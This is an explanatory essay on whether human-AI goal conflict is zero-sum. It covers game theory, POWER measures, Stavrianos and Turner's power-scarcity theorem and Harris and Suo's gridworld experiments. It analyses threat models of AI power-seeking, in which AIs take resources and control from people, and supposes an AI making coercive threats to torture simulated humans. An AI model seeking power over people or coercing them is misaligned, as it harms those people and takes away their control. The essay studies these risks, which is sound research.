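# Is conflict between human and AI goals zero-sum when both share one environment?

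## What "zero-sum" means for a person and an AI

In game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do, a zero-sum game is one where whatever one player gains, the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are standard examples. People also use the phrase loosely, for elections or any quarrel over something scarce. The debate about advanced artificial intelligence uses it in this looser sense, to ask whether an AI that pursues its own goal with the same land, energy and computers that people use can gain only at their expense.

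Some researchers expect the conflict to be roughly zero-sum. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) conjectures that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Others hope that people and AIs will need each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues against that hope. The two camps can easily misunderstand each other, because one person may use "zero-sum" to mean that payoffs add up to a fixed total, and another to mean that people will end up worse off than they were. Either claim can be true without the other.

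### Agents, goals and games

An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a robot or a program. At each moment the world is in some state, a full description of the situation that includes details like where everyone stands and how much charge the battery holds. Each action moves the world to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and these numbers represent the agent's goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, and an agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, compared with about 0.1% at γ = 0.5.

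Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, usually models a single agent with a Markov decision process. This consists of states, actions, a rule for moving between states, a reward function and a discount factor. Adding a second agent with its own reward function turns the model into what *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and other textbooks call a Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that treating the second agent as part of the environment is exact while that agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state) stays fixed, but fails once both agents are learning. A model that treats a person's habits as fixed therefore includes the AI adapting to the person but leaves out the person adapting to the AI.

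The standard prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain "by changing only her own policy" (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two farmers who each pump too much from a shared well may be in equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to pump less. A game may also have several equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this driving example to show how agents with the same aim can still collide.

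Hammond and colleagues sort games by how the players' objectives relate. In a common-interest game, the objectives are identical. In a constant-sum game, they are completely opposed, and the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. In a mixed-motive game, interests partly agree and partly conflict. Members of a relay team have a common interest because they win or lose together. Two runners competing for one gold medal are opposed even though they want the same thing, and so are a person and an AI that both want the same electricity.

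Pure opposition is rare among the simplest games, in which two players have two choices each. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) counts 144 distinct games of this kind if only the ranking of outcomes matters, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by joining forces. But the count is weak evidence about any actual environment, because it weights every game equally, and purely opposed games might come up often in a world with one scarce input.

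### Payoffs are utilities, not resources

The payoffs in a game are utilities, which measure how much a player wants each outcome, including how the player weighs a gamble against a sure thing. They are not amounts of money or energy. The essay *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* traces much of the confusion about the term to this distinction.

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the two match, and Bob wins if they differ. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, the payoffs always total 1. If Alice's payoffs are then multiplied by 100, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins. Neither has any reason to play differently, because a utility scale has no natural unit or zero. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about adding a constant to one side's rewards. A game therefore counts as constant-sum if some rescaling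 makes the totals constant. On a graph with one player's payoff on each axis, the outcomes of such a game lie on a downward-sloping straight line, whatever the units.

The essay also gives a simpler test. A game is not constant-sum if moving from one possible outcome to another would help at least one player and hurt nobody. Economists call such a move a Pareto improvement.

Suppose two parties must divide ten units of a rival resource, meaning that neither can use what the other uses. Each values x units at the square root of x, so the first unit is worth more than the tenth. An even split gives each a value of √5, or about 2.24. If they instead fight for everything at even odds, each gets an expected value of half of √10, or about 1.58, so both do better with the split. Each prefers any sure share above 2.5 units to the fight, since √2.5 is also about 1.58.

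The units always add up to ten, but the payoffs add up to 4.47 for an even split, 4 for nine units against one, and 3.16 for ten against none. No sure split is better for both parties than another, because moving a unit across always hurts whoever gives it up, so the parties are fully opposed over who gets how much. They also have a common interest in settling the matter without a fight, because when the two payoffs are plotted against each other, every sure split lies on a quarter circle (the squares of the payoffs sum to ten), while every all-or-nothing gamble lies on the straight line between the ends of that curve, which runs inside it.

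The political scientist James Fearon used this reasoning about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Two sides can divide 100 dollars, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for all of it at even odds. Each side would gain an average of 30 dollars by fighting, so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 is better for both. Even if fighting cost nothing, both would prefer some split to fighting as long as they dislike risk.

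That proviso matters a lot, as does Fearon's other assumption, that the prize can be divided. If each party in the ten-unit example instead values x units at exactly x, the even split and the fight are both worth 5, the game is constant-sum, and only a cost of fighting can make room for a deal. If each values x units at x squared, the even split is worth 25 and the fight is worth 50, so both would rather gamble. The resource is the same in all three versions, but they differ in how each party's valuation grows with its share, which can't be determined from the environment alone.

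### Attainable utility, POWER and empowerment

Something has terminal value to an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get what it wants for its own sake. Money, for example, has mostly instrumental value. The same things can be useful for many different goals, so two agents with unrelated final goals may still want the same position or supplies. Measures of power are attempts to quantify this general usefulness.

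The basic quantity is attainable utility: the most an agent can expect to achieve for a given goal from where it stands. For a reward function R, a state s and a discount factor γ, reinforcement learning writes it as V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ). Turner and colleagues average it over many possible goals and call the result POWER, in capitals:

$$\text{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

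Goals are drawn from the distribution D, and 𝔼 is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the discounted sum of future rewards into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with each value equally likely. In a dead end, the agent can get only that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, it can choose the higher of two rewards, so its POWER is 2/3. POWER increases with the number of states the agent can choose to end up in.

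A state's score depends on the choice of D. If every goal in D is to sit in the dead end, the dead end scores highest. The formula assumes perfect play, which can overstate an agent's power. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win. The formula also includes only one agent. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour high-POWER states in many environments, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from others.

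Empowerment is an older measure that does not depend on goals. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. This capacity is the largest mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another, in bits) that any way of acting could produce between the two. In a world without chance, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the agent can bring about.

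*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of how much the two measures can differ. A person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. In one arrangement, seven switches work, but none of them affects the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. In the other arrangement, the switches don't work, but the person can go straight to any of the four goals. The person can reach a goal at the first, second or third step, or never, so there are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

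The arrangement with the useless switches has much higher empowerment. But POWER over the four goals, with a reward of 1 for each step spent at the goal, is 0 with the switches and 1 without them. If D also contained goals about the positions of switches, the arrangement with the switches would score above 0, so POWER avoids the mistake only when D resembles what the person might want. This example is deliberately extreme. In 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked states by empowerment and by a score that rises as goals become more attainable, and found an average rank correlation of 0.58.

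### Three questions

Take a person and an AI in a world with four possible outcomes. The payoffs are invented.

| Outcome | Person | AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The AI does work that helps both | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| The AI takes most of the resources | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| The two fight | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The payoffs do not always add to a constant, and no rescaling can make them, because the person and the AI both prefer the outcome where the AI helps to the one where it is idle. One pair of outcomes that both sides rank the same way is enough to show that the conflict is not zero-sum.

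Across the four outcomes here, states that are good for the AI tend to be bad for the person, with a correlation of −0.36 between the two columns. Unlike a total, the correlation stays the same when either side's utilities are rescaled, but it does depend on which states are included. Without the fight, it would be −0.65. In a two-player constant-sum game, states that are better for one player must be worse for the other, and theorists have proved a version of this for POWER. In a mixed-motive game, the relationship can go either way, so it has to be measured. Researchers can also measure it across many pairs of goals at once by comparing the two agents' POWER state by state.

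Whether the AI's best outcome leaves the person worse off depends on the baseline. The AI does best by taking most of the resources, which leaves the person with 2. That is less than the 5 the person gets beside an idle AI, but more than the 1 the person gets from a fight.

A reader's comment on *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* uses two people arm-wrestling for a candy bar to show that the label depends on what would have happened otherwise. The contest is zero-sum if they would have had to divide the bar, positive-sum if there would have been no candy, and negative-sum if each would have had a bar anyway. *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* points out that somebody can still lose when the total rises, as when one person gains five dollars and another loses two. It is therefore safer to call a situation positive-sum only if some available outcome leaves both sides better off than a stated baseline.

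For a person and an AI there are three main candidates:

- No AI. The person's payoff in a world without the AI, which Mohseni calls the no-interaction baseline. Most people probably have this in mind when they ask whether AI will leave them better off.
- A passive or random AI. The AI exists but does nothing, or acts without any goal. This can be worse for the person than no AI at all, since an idle machine still takes up space and a random one may break things. It is easy to test in a simulation, where researchers need only swap one policy for another.
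- Failed bargaining. What each side gets if the two do not reach an agreement, known as the disagreement point. It may mean a fight, or only that the two stop cooperating.

The gap between the first and the last of these can be large. If the person in the ten-unit example had all ten units before the AI arrived, their payoff was √10, or 3.16. The AI can now force a fight at even odds, so the person's disagreement point is 1.58. An even split gives each side 2.24. It is peaceful, wastes nothing and is better for both than fighting, but it leaves the person 0.92 worse off than before the AI arrived. Mohseni's argument depends on this gap, because bargaining guarantees each party only its disagreement point, and a stronger party can push the weaker one's disagreement point below what it had before the two met.

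## Two extremes: separate worlds and constant-sum games

An AI can harm people only if its actions can affect them. In *A world in which the alignment problem seems lower stakes*, Alex Turner imagines a universe where they can't. People live in the left half of this universe. One of them writes down a goal for an AI, which then starts up in the right half. From then until the end of time, nothing in one half can affect or be observed from the other.

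Each side's utility is a sum over the two halves. For the person, if h is the whole history of the universe,

$$u_{\text{human}}(h)=u_{\text{human}}(h_{\text{left}})+u_{\text{human}}(h_{\text{right}})$$

and the AI's utility has the same form. Suppose the AI uses causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would bring about. The left half then adds the same amount to the AI's expected utility whichever action it takes, so this amount drops out of every comparison. The AI gains nothing by trying to kill people or take their resources, even if its goal puts a high value on paperclips in the left half.

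Even an agent that is alone would have uses for power, because survival, better thinking and more resources help with most goals. A commenter pointed this out, and Turner agreed. Turner was objecting to some arguments about AI that go straight from the premise that a smart AI will want power to the conclusion that it will hurt people, when whether that follows depends on the environment.

Most of the alignment problem remains after the separation. Human values are still hard to write down, and if the person gives the AI an incomplete measure of what people want, the AI will pursue that measure and sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. If the AI learns by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a neural network in small steps, it may still end up with a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Another commenter noted that the separation makes alignment harder in one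 way, because people can never watch the AI and correct it.

Commenters also disputed whether the stakes are lower. One argued that a person who cares about the right half still loses if the AI wastes it, and that assuming the person doesn't care only avoids the problem. Turner answered that the AI can't kill anyone in the left half, and that most mistakes would leave the right half merely worthless. The two sides use different baselines. A worthless right half is no loss to the person compared with a universe that has no AI and an empty right half, but it could be a great loss compared with what a well-aligned AI would have built there. Separation leaves the AI with nothing to gain from a fight, but it doesn't give the person and the AI a common interest, because they may still want completely opposite things for the right half.

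Even this depends on causal decision theory. Some other decision theories let an agent take account of how others would respond to predictions of its behaviour. Turner mentions an AI that commits to minimising human utility unless the left half turns out as well as possible for the AI. The AI couldn't communicate this threat, but people might predict it, and they might care about what happens in the right half, where the AI could simulate people and torture them. They would then have a reason to give in, and the AI would have a reason to make the commitment. Turner sets this possibility aside because the main point needs only one example of an environment where wanting power doesn't lead to attacking people.

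### POWER when interests are completely opposed

At the opposite extreme, each side's actions affect the other and their goals have nothing in common. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, worked out how much power the players of such a game can have at once. When other agents are present, the starting state no longer determines an agent's POWER, because what the agent can attain depends on what the others do. A member of a project team can achieve almost anything if the others follow every order, and almost nothing if they sabotage the work.

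Turner's first idea was to define power as what a player can enforce against everyone else's best efforts. The definition that Stavrianos and Turner chose holds the other players to whatever they are actually doing. It uses a Bayesian game, in which players have private information:

- Each player i receives a type t<sub>i</sub>, which determines the player's goal. Everyone knows the probabilities of the possible combinations of types, but each player sees only their own type.
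- The players choose actions at the same time. Player i's strategy σ<sub>i</sub> gives the probability of each action for each type.
- Player i receives a reward r<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>, a), which depends on the player's own type and on the list a of everyone's actions.

Let σ<sub>−i</sub> stand for the strategies of everyone except player i, and let f<sub>i</sub>(t<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>, σ<sub>−i</sub>) be the reward that player i can expect on average from action a<sub>i</sub>. The player's POWER is then

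$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

A player's POWER is the payoff the player would get from a best response to the other players, averaged over the goals the player might have. It does not depend on the strategy the player actually uses. In a chess game between two beginners, both have the POWER to win, because perfect play by either one would beat the other.

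The theorem concerns constant-sum games. If the rewards always total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof fits on one line:

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i\right]\;\ge\;\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim\sigma_i}\left[f_i\right]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\left[\sum_i r_i(t_i,a)\right]\;=\;c$$

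The left-hand side is total POWER. The inequality holds because what a player actually does can't be better than the player's best action. The next step regroups the averages, since the players' expected rewards add up to the expected total reward, which is c because the total is always c. Total POWER is therefore at least c, and it equals c exactly when every player is already choosing a best action for every type that can occur, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium of a Bayesian game.

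In matching pennies, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, so c = 0. Each player has only one type. If Alice, who wins when the coins match, and Bob both always show heads, Alice's best response is to keep showing heads and earn 1. Bob is losing, but he could earn 1 by switching to tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although their actual payoffs add up to 0. The total is higher because it counts both the win Alice gets from Bob's mistake and the win Bob could get by correcting it. If both instead choose heads or tails with equal odds, neither can average more than 0 by changing strategy, so total POWER is 0.

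### Scarce power and the fight over resources

Stavrianos and Turner generalize this into a principle they call power-scarcity: one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. In their view, POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

Stavrianos and Turner see the same pattern in their theorem as in Turner's earlier catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that unaligned goals tend to have optimal policies that cause catastrophes, because gaining power helps with those goals. A catastrophe, in this sense, destroys someone's ability to get what they want. Turner reasons that people who keep control of the future can usually still make it go well, and that an AI would normally take control from them only as a means to its own goal. Exceptions include an AI whose goal is best served by doing nothing and one that wants to hurt people for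 its own sake. The conjecture is about agents in a complex world, and Turner expects them to start fighting over resources only once they are advanced enough.

The theorem compares equilibrium with every other way of playing, but it does not imply that each improvement in a player's strategy lowers total POWER. Total POWER is low when players are hard to exploit, and a player who takes every opportunity to gain can be very easy to exploit. Suppose Bob shows heads 60% of the time while Alice chooses at random. Alice's POWER is 0.2 and Bob's is 0. If Alice notices Bob's habit and switches to always showing heads, her average payoff rises from 0 to 0.2. But Bob could now beat her every time, so his POWER rises from 0 to 1, and the total rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

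Scarcity in this sense also doesn't require anyone to take power from anyone else. When Alice and Bob move from always showing heads to choosing at random, both lose POWER. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so perfect players of one fixed game can't take POWER from each other. Taking POWER requires a game with several stages, in which one player can move into a position that is better for them and worse for the opponent. Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend their definition to such games, but the theorem covers only a single round.

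Total opposition is also a stronger assumption than it first seems. With two players, the AI's reward must equal a constant c minus the person's reward for every pair of types that can occur. If the person's goal could change while the AI's stayed the same, the rewards would no longer add up to c, so the AI must always want the exact reverse of whatever the person wants. This excludes an AI with an unrelated goal, which is the main worry behind the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It also excludes a person and an AI who would both be worse off after an asteroid strike.

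Turner later added a warning to the copy of the post on his own site. He wrote that treating a reward function as an AI's goal misdescribes how training works, because rewards adjust a network's behaviour and do not necessarily become its goal. The theorem still holds, but anyone applying it to a trained AI needs separate evidence about that AI's goals.

### Is the theorem obvious?

In the comments on the post, Adam Shimi called the result "pretty obvious", since when someone plays a constant-sum game better, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWER to add up to the constant however they played, and at first he didn't believe the theorem. He was excited to have a proof of something people already suspected, using a notion of power that mirrors the single-agent one. Shimi then realised that he had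 missed the difference between whether a player will win and how well the player could do if everyone else kept their strategies fixed, and said he was "a bit more excited".

For two players without private types, the mathematics was already standard. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for training programs to play games, defines a measure called exploitability. It adds up what each player could get from a best response, subtracts the constant and divides by two. The result is half the amount by which total POWER exceeds c. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), researchers widely use the measure to check how close a program is to equilibrium, because it is never negative and is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. Shimi therefore had a point about the mathematics. Stavrianos and Turner added the interpretation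 of this quantity as power, and an extension to any number of players with private goals.

Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected to the implication that the players have more total power when they all play badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought it misleading to force a varying quantity into a fixed sum, and said that the formal result captures something real about exploitable players. Both views are reasonable, but Kokotajlo's complaint matters more for whether people must lose. In matching pennies, the payoffs add to 0 whether POWER totals 2 or 0, so a fall in total POWER isn't evidence that anyone is worse off.

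### Between the extremes

Stavrianos and Turner suspected that games lie on a spectrum. At one end, where all players have identical rewards, total POWER would be as large as possible. At the other end, where players are opposed, their total POWER at equilibrium would be fixed. In between, the similarity of the players' goals would determine how scarce POWER is. A reader asked whether scarcity holds in games that aren't constant-sum, doubting it because a new idea in real life can open up options that nobody had before. Stavrianos replied "We conjecture this?" and said that they had proved only the constant-sum case.

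Only the last step of the proof uses the constant sum. The earlier steps show that in any game, total POWER is at least the expected total payoff, and the two are equal exactly at equilibrium. How total POWER changes with play therefore depends on the game. Suppose two drivers each get 1 if they pick the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

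| Game | How the players act | Total payoff | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Both always show heads | 0 | 2 |
| Matching pennies | Both choose at random | 0 | 0 |
| Driving | Both choose at random | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | Both keep left | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate | 4 | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | 2 | 2 |

When the drivers settle on a side, each gains POWER. While they choose at random, their POWER totals only 1, so identical goals don't guarantee the maximum. In the prisoner's dilemma, total POWER falls from 6 to 2 once both players follow their own interest and defect, and both get lower payoffs. POWER can therefore become scarce even when the players' goals aren't completely opposed.

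Stavrianos returned to the problem in *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* (2021). The new post had two aims: to define how aligned the players of any game are, and to relate this to the scarcity of POWER. It made more progress on the first. Writing u<sub>i</sub>(a) for player i's payoff when the players take actions a, Stavrianos starts from two inequalities that hold in every game:

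$$\sum_i u_i(a)\;\le\;\max_a\sum_i u_i(a)\;\le\;\sum_i\max_a u_i(a)$$

The left side is the total the players actually get, the middle is the largest total they could get together, and the right side is the total if each could somehow have their own favourite outcome at once. For two defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, these numbers are 2, 4 and 6. The gap between 2 and 4 comes from poor coordination, and the gap between 4 and 6 comes from conflicting goals. In a constant-sum game, the first gap is always zero because every outcome has the same total. The second gap is zero when everyone has the same payoff.

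Stavrianos defines alignment, α, as the negative of the second gap, so the highest possible score is 0. The prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies both score −2, even though the players in matching pennies have no common interest. Stavrianos attributes this to an arbitrary choice of reward sizes. That is a serious weakness in a measure of alignment, because rescaling the payoffs changes α. Adding a very unlikely but very good outcome, such as a lottery win, can also change the score drastically. Stavrianos does not present α as the final answer, and ends with a list of open questions, including how this work connects back to POWER-scarcity.

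Another of Stavrianos's posts, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021), looks at influence over a single outcome. A choice has IMPACT to the extent that it shifts the outcome's expected value. Stavrianos proves that total IMPACT, measured by adding up the variance of each contribution, cannot exceed the variance of the outcome. If ten people each toss a fair coin and the outcome is the number of heads, each toss accounts for a tenth of the variance. This limit applies even if all ten people want as many heads as possible, so limited influence does not by itself put people in conflict. Stavrianos conjectures a link between IMPACT and POWER but does not prove one.

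Turner also put the problem of measuring alignment to other researchers, in *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*, and considers an answer by Vanessa Kosoy to have solved it. Kosoy's measure holds Alice's strategy x fixed and places Bob's strategy y on a scale from the worst to the best that Bob could do for her:

$$\text{alignment of Bob with Alice}=\frac{u_A(x,y)-\min_{y'}u_A(x,y')}{\max_{y'}u_A(x,y')-\min_{y'}u_A(x,y')}$$

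Rescaling Alice's payoffs leaves the score unchanged, which removes one weakness of α. If Alice always shows heads in matching pennies, Bob scores 1 by showing heads and 0 by showing tails. Turner observes in *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form* that a selfless player can therefore be perfectly aligned with an opponent even in a zero-sum game. Bob is certain to get the lowest score only if he plays to win. When Alice chooses at random with equal odds, Bob's choice makes no difference to her and the formula becomes 0/0, so Kosoy suggests letting Bob choose after seeing Alice's strategy. The score measures how far Bob's behaviour serves Alice, but not how total POWER changes as their goals become more alike.

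*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) studies a more complex setting, in which several people each have an AI acting for them. It separates alignment from capabilities and shows that good outcomes require both. But the people in this model take no actions, so it leaves out conflict between a person and an AI over a shared environment. The paper lists this as a possible extension.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes, including gambles, that an agent can bring about. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the order, so power in this sense isn't inherently rival. Tarsney thinks it must be at least partly rival once people want different things and refuse to defer, because one person can then get an outcome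 only if the others can't prevent it.

Tarsney also argues that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they would lose a lot by seeking it or already have very good prospects without it. In a world of many strong parties, where nobody can get close to absolute power, the general usefulness of power predicts much less about what an AI will do. Tarsney leaves open the formal question of when most goals give an agent a reason to disempower others. Researchers have instead used small simulated worlds to measure the POWER of a person and an AI whose goals are merely unrelated.

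## A simulated human and AI with unrelated goals

*Instrumental convergence* (Edouard Harris and Simon Suo, 2022) tests whether two agents with unrelated final goals still want opposite things along the way. Working at Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded, they put a simulated human and a simulated AI in the same small world, gave them random goals, and measured how useful each situation was to each agent, which they call POWER. In the worlds they report, the agents did want opposite things, since situations that gave the AI high POWER tended to give the human low POWER.

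### The order of training

The worlds are gridworlds, boards of square cells where an agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring cell. Harris and Suo began with a single agent. A short-sighted agent had the most POWER at junctions, where several cells are one step away, and the least at dead ends. A far-sighted agent's POWER was concentrated near the middle of the board. In one maze, a junction near the edge is at least ten steps from the far corner, while a central junction is at most seven steps from any cell. A short-sighted agent rates the two about equally, but a far-sighted agent prefers the central one. Harris thought this hinted that far-sighted agents might compete for the same few cells, but said that experiments with one agent could not support a firm conclusion.

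With two agents, a state is a pair of positions. On a 3×3 grid each agent can be in any of nine cells, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. A goal is a list of 81 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each joint state, with every value equally likely. The experiment then runs in a fixed order:

1. Draw one goal for the human and one for the AI.
2. Train the human to pursue its goal while the AI moves at random. The random AI stands for a time before anyone has built a capable AI, when its parts behave like the rest of nature.
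3. Freeze the human's policy.
4. Train the AI to pursue its own goal as well as possible against the frozen human.
5. Work out how much reward each agent can expect from every state when the two policies run together.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of goals and take the average.

Harris and Suo chose this order because they expect powerful AIs to learn so much faster than humans that humans will seem static to them. This order also avoids a technical problem. If both agents adapted to each other, the same state could have a different POWER at each Nash equilibrium.

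Write R<sub>H</sub> and R<sub>A</sub> for the two goals, π<sub>H</sub> for the human's frozen policy and π<sub>A</sub> for the AI's trained policy. The two measures are

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_A)-R_H(s)\right]$$

$$\text{POWER}_A(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_A}_{R_A}(s\mid\gamma,\pi_H)-R_A(s)\right]$$

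V is the discounted reward an agent collects from state s when both agents follow these policies, and 𝔼 averages over the pairs of goals. As in the single-agent formula, the result is a weighted average of future rewards. In their main text, Harris and Suo subtract R<sub>A</sub> in the human's formula too. This looks like a slip, since they subtract R<sub>H</sub> in their technical appendix. It doesn't change the numbers, because both rewards average 1/2 in every state.

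The two formulas look alike but measure different things. The AI's policy is the best possible reply to the human, so its POWER still measures what it could attain. The human's policy was the best one against a randomly moving AI, and it is usually no longer the best once the AI has a goal. Harris and Suo's number for the human is therefore the reward the human actually gets by keeping that policy, which is closer to a measure of how well the human fares than of what the human could do. Stavrianos and Turner's definition would instead use the reward from the human's best available reply.

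The experiment then compares two correlations. The goal correlation, β, measures how similar the two agents' rewards are. The POWER correlation, α, measures whether states that are good for one agent across many possible goals are also good for the other.

### Identical and unrelated goals on a small grid

If the AI always has exactly the human's goal, β is 1. The two agents then receive the same reward at every moment, so their POWERs are equal in all 81 states and α is also 1. This follows from the definitions. The human's POWER is 0.9139 when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swap places. The human does slightly better with the AI in the centre because the AI knows how the human will move and can make better use of its options.

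An AI that shares the human's goal also can't leave the human worse off than the random AI did, even though the human never adapts. The AI picks the policy that earns the human the most, and it could have picked moving at random.

If the two goals are independent, β is 0. The human still does best in the centre, but now prefers the AI to be in a corner. The AI also does best in the centre, and the human's position hardly matters to it. Across the 81 states, α is about −0.5.

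Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, meaning that when two agents have unrelated goals, states that are useful to one tend to be bad for the other. They conclude that such agents will on average compete. The term describes the whole set of states, and even agents whose POWERs rise and fall together can compete over part of their world. In Harris and Suo's example, two friends playing the video game Minecraft may both benefit from what they build together, but only one can mine any given block of gold.

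The agents on this grid can share a cell and pass through each other, so neither can block the other, and there are no resources to use up. Harris and Suo found it remarkable that misalignment appeared without physical contact. The misalignment came from how they defined the goals.

### Where the conflict comes from

Each reward belongs to a joint state, which combines the human's position with the AI's. When the AI moves to another cell, the human therefore faces a completely new set of rewards without having moved. The top-left cell may give the human a high reward while the AI is in the centre, but a low one once the AI has moved to the edge. Harris and Suo acknowledge this indirect interaction in a footnote.

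A smaller world makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the human chooses between two places and the AI does the same, only the next step counts, and each agent gives each of the four combinations a random value between 0 and 1. The human expects the AI to choose at random, and so picks the place with the better average. The AI knows which place the human will pick and chooses its own place accordingly. The average payoffs, which are also the two agents' POWERs when only one step counts, are:

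| What the AI can do and wants | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| It has only one place to go, unrelated goal | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| It moves at random between two places, unrelated goal | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| It chooses between two places, unrelated goal | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| It chooses between two places, same goal as the human | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| It chooses between two places, opposite goal | 0.450 | 0.550 |

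If the AI has only one place to go, the human picks the better of two random values, which averages 2/3. If the AI has two places, the human must pick the better of two averages. Averages vary less than single values, so the human gains less by choosing, and the human's payoff falls to 0.617. The AI's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.667 because it now has a choice. The 3×3 grid shows the same pattern, with higher payoffs for the AI and lower ones for the human where the AI has more freedom. Extending this one-step calculation to that grid, where an agent has three moves in a corner, four at an edge and five in the centre, gives a POWER correlation of about −0.6, close to the −0.5 that Harris and Suo measured.

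The second and third rows show that the AI can gain without the human losing. The human gets 0.617 whether the AI wanders at random or pursues an unrelated goal with full knowledge of what the human will do, while the AI gains 0.167 by pursuing its goal. From the human's side, an unrelated goal is as likely to send the AI to one place as to the other, so it does no more harm than random movement does. The POWER correlation is still negative because it compares states in which the AI has few options with states in which it has many, not an AI that pursues a goal with one that doesn't.

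The human's smaller loss, from 0.667 to 0.617, comes from failing to predict the AI. If the human knew how the AI would respond to each choice, the human could again pick the better of two values and get 0.667, and the AI would still get 0.667. In this one-step world, then, unrelated goals lead to conflict only because the human still treats a purposeful AI as random noise.

The calculation does not carry over exactly to agents that look further ahead. A far-sighted AI heads for useful positions and stays near the states it likes instead of spreading evenly over the board, which may help or hurt a human who expects it to wander. But at any planning horizon, all the misalignment in the experiments without contact comes from goals that attach to joint states. If each agent cared only about its own cell, and the two could still pass through each other, the human's POWER would depend only on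 the human's position and the AI's only on the AI's. The correlation across all pairs of positions would then be exactly zero.

Whether this is realistic depends on what the two agents want. People care about what an AI does elsewhere in their world, for example whether it runs a hospital or a weapons factory. But how much they like being at home probably doesn't change at random every time a robot crosses the street. The random goals in these grids make each agent's satisfaction depend about as heavily as possible on the other's position, so they tend to exaggerate the conflict between agents that care mostly about their own situation.

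### How much agreement is enough

Harris and Suo also asked how similar the goals must be before the POWER correlation, α, stops being negative. On the 3×3 grid, α was negative when the goal correlation was below about 0.2 and rose smoothly to 1 as the goal correlation increased beyond that. They concluded that the human has to make a real effort to align the AI just to reach a neutral relationship.

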